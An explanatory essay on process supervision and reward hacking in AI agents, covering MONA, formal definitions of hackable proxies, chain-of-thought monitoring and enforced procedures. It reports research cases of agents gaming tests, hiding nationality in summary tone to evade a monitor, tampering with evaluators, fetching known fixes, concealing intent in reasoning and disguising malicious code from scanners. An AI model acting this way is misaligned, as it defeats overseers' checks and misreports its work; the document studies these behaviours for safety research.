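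Some new methods work out step rewards from the final result. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge steps using only labels for whole trajectories. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's internal attention to estimate which earlier steps mattered to the final response, then rewards or penalises those steps depending on how well the task ended. On one benchmark, this improved results with 29.9% fewer interactions. But if the final check accepts a cheat, such methods can also reward the steps that made the cheat work.

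### Ought's argument

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the safety case for process supervision, writing for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. They describe a spectrum of systems. At one end, developers adjust the whole system to improve its final results. At the other, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each one directly.

People already trust some results because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest a comparable process for deciding whether to take iron supplements: clarify the question, search for studies, discard irrelevant or unreliable ones, and summarise the rest. If no studies remain, the next step is to relax the question and search again.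 This is a partial procedure because each step still requires judgment.

They claim two advantages for supervising process. It works when results arrive too late to train on, as with a 30-year forecast. It also removes the outcome measure that an agent could game. A business adviser trained to maximize recorded profits may learn to falsify the records, but it would gain no reward from doing so if training instead rewarded advice that a supervisor finds sensible beforehand.

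The second advantage is limited, because rewarding steps replaces one proxy with another, the supervisor's opinion. Ought also concedes that training a whole system on its results will almost always do better on any single metric, and that image recognition and language processing both moved toward this kind of training. Training on results can also change what the parts do. In a small example, Andre and Russell's delivery robot used its navigation routine to stay in the mail room.

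### How MONA works

Scoring steps does not prevent gaming if training still adds the scores up, because an agent will then accept a slightly worse score now for a much better one later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose removing this incentive with MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

They separate *single-step* reward hacking, in which one bad action earns a high reward, from *multi-step* reward hacking, which needs at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. An agent that weakens a test and then submits bad work is doing multi-step reward hacking.

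In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γ · V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from there. MONA replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A(s, a) is an overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Training then works like this:

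1. The agent takes a step and receives any immediate reward.
2. The overseer scores how useful the step seems, without using its actual consequences.
3. Training adjusts the agent's policy for that step according to the sum of the two numbers.
4. The agent continues, but later rewards never count towards the earlier step.

Suppose the refund agent summarises a request and then decides it from the summary alone. It could write an accurate summary or one slanted towards a refund. In this example, γ is 1 and the summary's score includes the overseer's approval.

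| Summary | Score for the summary | Expected reward for the decision | Ordinary total | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Slanted | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the slanted summary because it increases the reward from the next step. MONA favours the accurate summary as long as the overseer rates it slightly higher, even if the overseer doesn't know why the agent might slant a summary.

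Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under MONA has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

Short-sighted training can still produce far-sighted behaviour, because the overseer can look ahead when approving each step. If the approval for each step equals the reward an expert could expect to earn afterwards, MONA produces a policy at least as good as the expert's. The proof assumes perfect training and an overseer who can supply these approval values.

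### Three tests against ordinary training

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Both methods used the same rewards, including rewards for individual steps. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024.

In the programming experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. This agent earned less training reward but did better on hidden tests.

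The model started with a prompt telling it to be a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. The researchers acknowledge that this may have affected learning in subtle ways.

In the *loan* test, the model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

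0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary agent scored higher than this while almost never triggering the monitor. It had hidden each applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's gap between income and expenses favourably, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little income left. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The change made little difference to the MONA agent's score, which was about 0.4.

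The third test, *Camera Dropbox*, is a simple game on a 4×4 grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original experiment's public data and adds a trial with a less reliable overseer.

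| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a policy that already played the game correctly. Real overseers don't have one, so Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended or hacked behaviour. The agent trained with these classifiers never cheated, but it usually failed the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The third row is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

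### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection weakens if the overseer looks at the outcome before giving approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan test. They passed each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model and based approval on whether the copy's decision was correct. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, because the copy also responded to tone.

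Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval. In the most restrictive, the overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, the overseer asks whether the step seems useful for the agent to build on. In the least restrictive, the overseer runs the whole task, sees the final reward and scores the step accordingly, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect measured results to improve and safety to decline as approval becomes less restrictive.

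By this standard, many of the new step rewards for agents, including those in *AttnSR*, are outcome supervision. The shop would make the same mistake if it approved an agent's case notes only when the customer later gave a five-star rating.

### What the approach gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA reduces multi-step hacking but not single-step hacking. In the programming test, an agent could still write a program that stores the expected answer to each test case. In conversation, it could still flatter the user. They argue that a single bad step is often easier to detect, if the developer keeps steps small enough for the overseer to judge. If the refund agent checks the rules, pays and writes to the customer in one step, MONA offers no protection against hacking within that step.

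An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. An overseer who thought Move 37 was a blunder would not have approved it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could still mostly detect and correct. They presented it as preparation for agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

The loss may extend well beyond brilliant moves. Suppose the refund agent has read a dozen complaints and proposes asking a supplier about one batch of heaters. An overseer who sees only this proposal can't tell whether it is useful. To judge it, they would have to read the complaints too, which on a long project could take almost as much work as doing the task. They would also have to rank the useful proposal above many others that look equally sensible, because the training doesn't reward the agent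 for the final result.

Overseers are most likely to undervalue steps that gather information. An experienced investigator often follows a hunch that is hard to justify until the answer arrives, but overseers have to approve the step before then. Giving them more time or AI assistants would reduce the problem but make training more expensive.

The safety argument is strongest for cases where an agent accidentally gains something, such as access to another department's accounts, that helps it finish a task. Ordinary training would reinforce whatever gave it the access. Training that never bases rewards on real consequences would not, even if the agent reasoned privately for hours before proposing each step, as long as it could not act on the world during that time.

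The argument is weaker when applied to the preferences an agent acquires. To predict an overseer's approval, a model needs expectations about the future, and it might also acquire preferences about the future as it learns. Those preferences could match the overseer's in every training case but differ in an unfamiliar one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. MONA removes a training incentive to cheat over several steps, but a model may have other reasons to do so.

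### Rewarding good planning without a checked answer

Other researchers reward the process mainly because they have no reliable way to check the answer. In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) divide an agent into a planner, which calls search and coding tools, and a summariser, which writes the answer. They train only the planner. A language model judges several times whether the planner's tool calls are complete enough for the task. The reward is the average of these judgements, minus penalties for repeated calls and tool errors.

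They compared this with training a whole agent on a model's judgment of its final answers. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, rewarding tool use raised the completeness score on hard questions from 44.4% to 54.5%. That score uses the same measure as the reward, so some improvement was to be expected. Accuracy on 855 questions with known answers is better evidence, and it rose from 45.2% to 51.6% even though the summariser had no extra training.

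Li and colleagues also had people label 925 trajectories and their answers. Judgments of tool use matched the human labels 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for judgments of answers. Judging the process was therefore more reliable for these tasks, but it still disagreed with the human labels about a quarter of the time. The method is also not a form of MONA, because training still optimises the whole series of tool calls. A planner could learn to make searches that look thorough to the judge but add nothing to the answer.

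### Penalising suspect behaviour in coding

Developers can also keep the outcome reward and penalise steps that suggest cheating. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) tests this on agents that fix bugs in real software. An agent earns a reward if its fix passes a set of tests. But the tests check only the final code, so an agent can also pass by finding the original programmer's fix online.

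The Qwen Team removed later changes from the software's history and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, then studied which forms of cheating still worked. Agents that tampered with the evaluation software passed 41.5% of the time, below the overall rate of 60.0%. Agents that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time. Only 4.3% of trajectories involved this kind of retrieval, but training would tend to reinforce it.

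The team therefore added a monitor that reads a log of the agent's commands, network access and file changes. It looks for known patterns, such as opening the original fix, and reduces the reward when it finds one. At intervals during training, a reviewing agent examines new trajectories for shortcuts the monitor has missed, and the team adds those that recur. (The patterns resemble procedural rewards written as searches over trajectories.)

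| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspect behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspect behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Suspect behaviour, passed or failed | 37.8% | 1.3% |

The total pass rate (the sum of the first two rows) fell by almost eight percentage points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that cheated more. The penalty also seems to have led the agent to solve more problems legitimately, so the lower pass rate did not reflect a loss of useful ability.

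However, the same monitor both penalized cheating and measured it. A shortcut that matched none of the monitor's patterns would appear in the table as a clean pass. The regular reviews make this less likely, but a separate reward-hacking benchmark would be a stronger test.

### When visible reasoning becomes a target

The main objection to rewarding process is that it could teach models to hide what they are doing. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a frontier model's chain of thought often contained explicit plans to subvert a task, and that another language model could detect them effectively. If developers penalise such statements, a model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

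In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi tells developers to train only on a model's outputs, never on the reasoning they monitor for misbehaviour. He cites OpenAI's finding that models under enough pressure learn to hide their intent in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that reading the reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone, so without it developers could miss much of that misbehaviour.

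Developers have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, in some training runs. It found no clear sign that monitors could read the reasoning less well, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to avoid such grading. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents might lead developers to overlook deliberate misbehaviour, and that later models could partly inherit the habit of concealing it if they learn from earlier models' reasoning.

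Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't guarantee that it stays readable. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that training on checkable answers sometimes made reasoning more informative to a monitor, but the effect depended strongly on the training data.

Supporters of process supervision can reply that rewarding an agent's steps is different from rewarding its written reasoning. The Qwen Team's monitor uses logged actions. An agent can stop writing "I will look up the original fix" and still look it up, but if the log is complete, it will show the network access. Similarly, if the payment system keeps the record of approvals, the refund agent can't obtain an employee's approval just by writing that it has one.

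The reply is less convincing when the step is text. The summary in the loan test was a required step, and the ordinary agent used it to conceal information. But the penalty may not have caused this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still encoded nationality in the summary's tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The reward for the final decision was enough to encourage a hidden signal.

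An agent can also disguise its actions. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious code. If training penalises it whenever a scanner detects the code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. It is therefore safer to base rewards on logs of the effect that matters, such as a payment leaving the shop's account, than on logs of a sign that usually accompanies that effect.

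Training can also score an agent's intermediate outputs against evidence. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) checks whether these outputs meet explicit conditions and are supported by the recorded evidence, and keeps this score separate from the final answer's. The shop could require a case note that names the refund rule and the delivery date, then check both against its own records. It could leave the agent's private reasoning out of the reward and have a monitor read that reasoning for signs that the agent chose the refund before looking for a rule.

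## When limiting an agent's choices makes a flawed measure safe

A developer who can't fix a flawed reward can still use a partial procedure to rule out some of the policies that would exploit it. In program sketching, ruling out programs never increases the number of wrong ones that pass the tests. Rewards are harder to analyse because they only rank policies.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) found that whether an agent can safely optimise a proxy depends heavily on which policies the agent can choose from.

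### Reversed rankings

Let J\*(π) be the true reward that a policy π can expect to earn in total, and J̃(π) the proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards *hackable* on a set of policies Π if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

J̃(π) > J̃(π′) and J\*(π) < J\*(π′)

In words, the proxy ranks π above π′, but the true reward ranks it below. If Π contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable* on Π. A pair that ties on either reward doesn't count.

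Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A *trivial* proxy scores every policy in Π the same, so it gives the agent no guidance. An *equivalent* proxy ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, so its flaws make no difference. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy can be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

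| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, but the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen, so the rewards are hackable. A proxy that rewarded both the attic and the bedroom would be unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen.

A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose it gives 1 point for every room. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy never ranks one set of rooms above another that is worth more. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, by 2 to 1, although they are worth only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a proxy can leave out. The designer has to check that the proxy doesn't reverse the order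 of any two sets of rooms, and a house with 20 rooms has over a million sets.

### Two theorems and a correction

The theorems use a policy's *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's total reward is the sum of each count times the reward for that action in that state. For the cleaning robot, the counts show which rooms it cleans, such as (1, 0, 1) for the attic and kitchen.

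The *open-region theorem* covers large sets of policies. A set contains an open region if it includes some policy whose action probabilities could all change slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither is trivial, then for all π and π′ in the set

J̃(π) < J̃(π′) if and only if J\*(π) < J\*(π′)

The rewards are therefore equivalent, and no imperfect but useful proxy is safe. The set of all policies contains an open region, as do the set of policies that score close to the maximum and the set of policies that rarely act at random. The theorem therefore still applies if a developer assumes that training will find only high-scoring policies.

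The *finite-set theorem* is more encouraging. If Π is finite and its visit counts do not all lie on one line, then every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable on Π but neither trivial nor equivalent to that reward. For example, the theorem applies to the robot's eight possible sets of rooms, as long as the robot never chooses between them at random.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition about the line, which Skalse and colleagues had left out. An agent with only two policies shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose the owner prefers policy A to policy B. A proxy that also ranks A higher is equivalent, one that ranks B higher is hackable, and one that ranks them equally is trivial, so every unhackable proxy is either equivalent or trivial. The same is true of any number of policies on a line, because every reward ranks them in order along the line,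 in the opposite order, or all equally. The paper describes the correction as minor, since most sets of policies meet the condition.

The proof of the finite-set theorem gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Two policies have to tie before their ranking can reverse, so the reward at the first tie is the safe proxy. It ties some policies that the true reward ranked differently, but it doesn't reverse any ranking. If the visit counts lie on a line, all the policies tie at once, and the reward at that point is trivial.

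The finite-set theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but a particular proxy can still be unsafe. For example, the attic-only proxy is hackable even though the robot has just eight options. To make a given proxy unhackable, a procedure has to exclude at least one policy from every reversed pair.

A claim that a reward is unhackable therefore means little without the set of policies it covers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects a flawed reward by asking people to compare trajectories. The paper proves, under assumptions that include error-free comparisons, that the repaired reward is unhackable once the trained policy stops changing. But the proof covers only the trained policy and one reference policy, so it rules out a reversal only between those two.

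### Fixing the order of the rooms

Suppose a procedure requires the robot to clean the rooms in a fixed order and lets it decide only when to stop. This leaves four of the eight policies. The proxy still rewards only cleaning the attic.

| Rooms cleaned before stopping | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Proxy if the attic comes first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy if the attic comes second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
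| Proxy if the attic comes last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In all three orders, the proxy never falls as the true value rises, so it is unhackable. For example, if the robot must clean the attic first, it can no longer clean the bedroom and kitchen without the attic, which was one of the two policies that the proxy originally ranked in the wrong order.

A robot with an unhackable proxy can still stop early, because the proxy gives it a reason to clean only as far as the rewarded room. If the attic is the rewarded room and comes first, the robot earns its full reward after cleaning one room. If the attic comes last, the robot earns nothing until every room is clean.

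Skalse and colleagues don't discuss partial procedures, so applying their theorems to one is an inference. The theorems suggest that whoever writes a procedure should reward a step near the end and have software enforce the steps before it. If the shop rewards its refund agent for looking up orders, it may get only lookups. It should get the whole procedure if it rewards the confirmation to the customer instead and the agent can't send one without completing the earlier steps.

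A late reward is harder to learn from because the robot rarely reaches it by chance. A robot that decides at random before each room whether to continue finishes a three-room house one time in eight, but a 20-room house only about once in a million attempts. The developer can add rewards for earlier rooms without creating reversals, as long as no reward is negative and each further room is worth something to the owner.

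The procedure's author has to be right that every required step is worth taking. Suppose cleaning the attic ruins some stored paintings, so that cleaning it is worth −5 to the owner. With the attic last, the true values become 0, 1, 2 and −3, and the proxy rewards only the worst result.

Fixing the order also doesn't prevent reversals at a choice point, so customer ratings remain hackable. The refund agent's procedure lets it either refund the worn coat, which would probably earn a higher rating, or escalate the case, which would be better for the shop.

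### Letting the robot flip coins

The robot has so far made every decision with certainty, but the reversal returns if it can choose at random. Suppose the attic comes first, and the robot flips a coin to decide whether to clean everything or nothing. Its average proxy score is 0.5 and its average true value is 1.5. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both, so it ranks above the coin flip under the proxy and below it under the true reward.

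This also holds for a biased coin. A robot that cleans the whole house 99 times out of 100, and otherwise does nothing, has a proxy score of 0.99 and a true value of 2.97. The proxy still ranks it below a robot that always cleans only the attic.

The reversal also returns if the attic comes last. The fair coin again gives 0.5 and 1.5, while cleaning the other two rooms and stopping gives 0 and 2.

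This can be shown on a graph where each policy is a point, with its proxy score on the horizontal axis and its true value on the vertical axis. Choosing between two policies at random gives average scores on the straight line between their points. If the agent can mix its policies freely, these lines fill a shape. Any shape with an area contains two points where one is higher but further to the left, which is a reversal. Reversals can be avoided only if all the points lie on a straight line. If that line rises, the rewards are equivalent, and if it is horizontal or vertical, one of them is trivial.

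This argument covers an agent that flips a coin once to choose a policy and then follows that policy throughout. Skalse and colleagues point out that randomising at every step is different. In a hallway, an agent that flips once at the start goes all the way left or all the way right, whereas one that flips at every step wanders. Their open-region theorem covers agents that randomise at every step.

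The graph argument depends only on which policies are permitted, so it should apply inside a partial procedure too. If an agent can randomise freely at its choice points, including the choice states of a hierarchical abstract machine, a useful proxy is hackable unless it ranks the permitted policies exactly as the true reward does. This is relevant to language models, which normally generate text by sampling each word from a set of probabilities.

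Some randomness can be allowed without causing reversals. Suppose the attic comes first, and the robot either does nothing or always cleans the attic before deciding at random when to stop. Every policy that includes the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true value between 1 and 3, and doing nothing is worst on both measures. This set contains infinitely many policies but no reversals. Skalse and colleagues give a similar abstract example, and a similar set that does contain reversals.

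An agent may still end up with a good policy despite a reversal. With the attic last, the robot can get a proxy score of 1 only by cleaning the whole house every time, so a perfect optimiser would still do what the owner wants. The danger arises while the agent is still learning, when it could raise its proxy score from 0 to 0.5 by switching from two clean rooms to the fair coin, which would lower the true value from 2 to 1.5.

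### Steps that only look finished

The ordered versions also assume that a room counts as cleaned only if it is clean. Suppose the attic comes last and the robot can hide dirt under rugs in the other two rooms. If it hides the dirt there and then cleans the attic properly, it scores 1 on both measures. If it cleans the other two rooms properly and stops, it scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true measure, so the worse outcome again gets the higher proxy score, this time without any coin flips. If the robot can hide the attic's dirt as well, it can get the highest proxy score without cleaning anything.

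Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot to collect four units of dirt and take them to a bin, but its reward came from a sensor that counted squares without visible dirt. The robot learned to cover dirt with rugs, and it scored 23 out of a possible 24 without taking any dirt to the bin.

Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt it had picked up but not delivered. In this small world, those are the only ways to remove dirt from the sensor's view without delivering it. The number of units that disappear from view therefore equals the number delivered plus the number faked. If software allows at most K fakes, then

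units delivered ≥ units removed from view − K

Osei proved this bound but tested only the penalty, not a hard limit. The penalised robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. It also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, because random exploration was unlikely to find the longer route to the bin. The guarantee depends on recognising every possible fake, which is feasible in a 25-square world that the researcher designed, but an online shop has no complete list of fakes.

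### Why the definition is so strict

One reversed pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find either one. Skalse and colleagues chose this standard because reinforcement learning is unpredictable. Training often stops short of the best policy, and behaviour can change suddenly along the way. They wanted a guarantee that raising the proxy score would never lower the true reward.

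Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. If a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, a policy of doing so would create a reversal, because the proxy would not reward it. But the robot is very unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite experiments with deliberately flawed proxies in which optimisation led to hacking in five of nine settings.

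One way to relax the definition is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a related problem, in which an agent has the right reward but a faulty model of its surroundings. A reversal counts only if the two options differ by more than a chosen amount, ε, in both rankings. For the cleaning robot with the attic first, this version would tolerate every coin-flip reversal if ε were half a room. Skalse and colleagues suggest a version that considers only the loss in true value. By that measure, preferring the attic alone to the robot that is 99% reliable loses almost two rooms.

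Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the strict definition "clearly too restrictive" and propose one that starts from a *base policy*, such as the way people already do a task. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow among ordinary drivers, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe simulated self-driving cars that maximised it by blocking a motorway entrance so that other cars couldn't join.

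Suppose the owner's old robot flipped a coin for each room and cleaned 1.5 rooms on average. Under that policy, the attic-only proxy correlates at about 0.58 with the true value, so it looks reasonable. A new robot that must start with the attic, and stops there, doubles the average proxy score from 0.5 to 1 but cleans only one room. This counts as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition but not under Skalse and colleagues', as long as the new robot makes no random choices, because the old robot's policy is then no longer permitted. The comparison with the old robot is more useful to an owner deciding whether to replace it.

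Neither definition measures how much harm an agent does. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that a hackable proxy can still lead to a beneficial policy. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic is better than no robot. They suggest first comparing the results of deploying an agent with the results of not deploying it. To judge how serious a loss is, they add a much lower reference point, the value of a world that bears no relation to what people want.

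### Other ways to limit an agent

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies (as a partial procedure does), limiting optimisation, or using methods that don't optimise a reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise an agent for straying from the base policy's usual states and actions. They prove a lower bound on the resulting improvement in true reward. The more strongly the proxy correlates with true reward, the smaller the penalty needs to be. Nobody has to write out the steps, but the method needs a base policy worth staying close to.

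*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. The proofs don't cover objectives that depend directly on actions, such as a reward for following required steps.

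Laidlaw and colleagues also object that constraints on an agent only move the difficulty from designing the reward to specifying the constraints. This is true of the cleaning robot, since the attic-only proxy leads to a clean house only if the procedure's author knows to put the attic last. But the author needs to know only that every room is worth cleaning and that the robot can't fake the work, not how much each room is worth.

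## Enforced steps compared with written instructions: accuracy, shortcuts and cost

The attic-only proxy can be safe if software holds the robot to a fixed order of rooms. But enforcing steps also removes options that an agent might have used well. Schabert and Peters measured both effects when they compared advisory and enforced business procedures.

### One procedure in two forms

The tasks come from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from SOPBench, the customer-service benchmark used to test ContrAgent. Experts in fields such as healthcare, logistics and finance wrote its standard operating procedures. A language model then generated case data and simulated tools, which the experts checked. Each task gives an agent one case, such as a business to verify or a shipment of dangerous goods to classify, and has a known correct answer.

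Schabert and Peters first rewrote the procedures more precisely. The new versions name the exact tool for each step, give the thresholds for each decision, cover unusual cases, and use MUST, SHOULD and MAY to separate requirements from recommendations. The models then received the same text either all at once (the *prompt* condition) or one instruction at a time (the *step* condition). In the step condition, the model called a tool to get each instruction and had to report a result before getting the next.

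The experiment included 15,475 trials across 13 business areas. It used four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ministral 3 8B is small and cheap, while DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 are much larger.

For each trial, Schabert and Peters compared the tools the model called with the tools the procedure required:

coverage = required tools that the model called / all required tools

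A trial counted as adherent if its coverage was at least one half. A correct answer from a trial with lower coverage is an *ungrounded answer*. For example, the refund agent would give an ungrounded answer if it correctly refused to refund the worn coat but had not opened the order or the refund rules.

### Fewer shortcuts and fewer correct answers

With the procedure in the prompt, between 2.1% and 4.5% of each model's trials ended in an ungrounded answer. With enforced steps, the share was 0.2–0.3%. Adherence rose for every model, from 76% to 95% for Ministral and from 95% to 99% for Kimi.

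The effect on accuracy depended on the model. The table shows how the share of trials in each category changed when Schabert and Peters moved the procedure from the prompt to the server. The first two rows add up to the third, apart from rounding.

| Change in percentage points | Ministral | DeepSeek | GLM | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and adherent | +6.5 | +0.4 | −2.9 | −1.7 |
| Correct but ungrounded | −4.2 | −2.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
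| All correct answers | +2.3 | −2.5 | −4.7 | −3.8 |

The three larger models all gave fewer correct answers. DeepSeek's whole loss came from the disappearance of shortcut answers, which were correct but lacked the required steps. The same change explains about half the loss for GLM and Kimi. The rest is a drop in supported answers, although Kimi's drop in supported answers is small enough to be chance. Ministral's supported accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but about two thirds of that gain came from supported answers replacing shortcut answers. Its total accuracy therefore rose by only 2.3 points, which could also be chance.

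Shortcuts were most common in business verification, where each model had 90 cases:

| Correct answers out of 90 | Prompt: adherent | Prompt: ungrounded | Steps: adherent | Steps: ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 28 | 22 | 36 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 37 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM | 45 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi | 37 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

With the procedure in the prompt, 31–49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded. When the steps were enforced, DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 to 35, almost entirely because its 36 ungrounded answers disappeared. Kimi's correct answers fell from 71 to 54, but its grounded answers rose from 37 to 54.

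Whether Kimi got better or worse depends on why the company wants the answers. A bank that must prove it verified its customers can't use an approval made without the checks, but a shop that only wants its email sorted into folders has just lost 17 correct answers.

Enforcement also made the agents' paths more uniform. Among adherent trials, the share that followed the most common sequence of tool calls rose from 65% to 78% for DeepSeek and from 70% to 77% for GLM. When classifying dangerous goods, GLM used six different sequences with the prompt and only one with enforced steps. Ministral was an exception. It followed the procedures far more often with enforced steps, but it also used more sequences.

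### Better wording and more shortcuts

Schabert and Peters also tried the original procedures in a preliminary test with DeepSeek, so the effect of rewriting them can be compared with the effect of enforcement.

| DeepSeek, average over 12 areas | All correct answers | Correct and adherent |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure in the prompt | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Rewritten procedure in the prompt | 82.6% | 78.4% |
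| Rewritten procedure, enforced steps | 78.0% | 77.8% |

Rewriting the procedures raised supported accuracy by almost 18 points, and then enforcing the rewritten steps left it about the same. A company with vague procedures therefore has more to gain from rewriting them clearly than from using a server to enforce them.

However, the rewriting also created most of the shortcuts. The share of DeepSeek's correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. Schabert and Peters explain that the precise version let the model infer answers without calling the tools. If a procedure states exactly which combination of facts leads to a rejection, a model can often guess the decision from the case file. Making a procedure clearer may therefore also make it easier to skip.

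### Tasks that gained and tasks that lost

The averages don't show the large differences between business areas. The table gives the change in supported accuracy, averaged over the four models, for the areas with the largest gains and losses.

| Business area | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Detecting spoofed traffic | +39.8 |
| Registering patients | +13.3 |
| Verifying businesses | +7.6 |
| Detecting referral abuse, harder version | −14.0 |
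| Classifying videos | −21.6 |

Enforcing the steps helped most where models had followed the written procedure poorly. In the traffic task, Ministral's supported accuracy rose from 6% with the prompt to 64% with enforcement, and DeepSeek's rose from 9% to 68%. GLM and Kimi improved less, from about 50% to 72%. The gain in patient registration came mostly from GLM, which rose from 48% to 100%, while Kimi fell from 98% to 91%.

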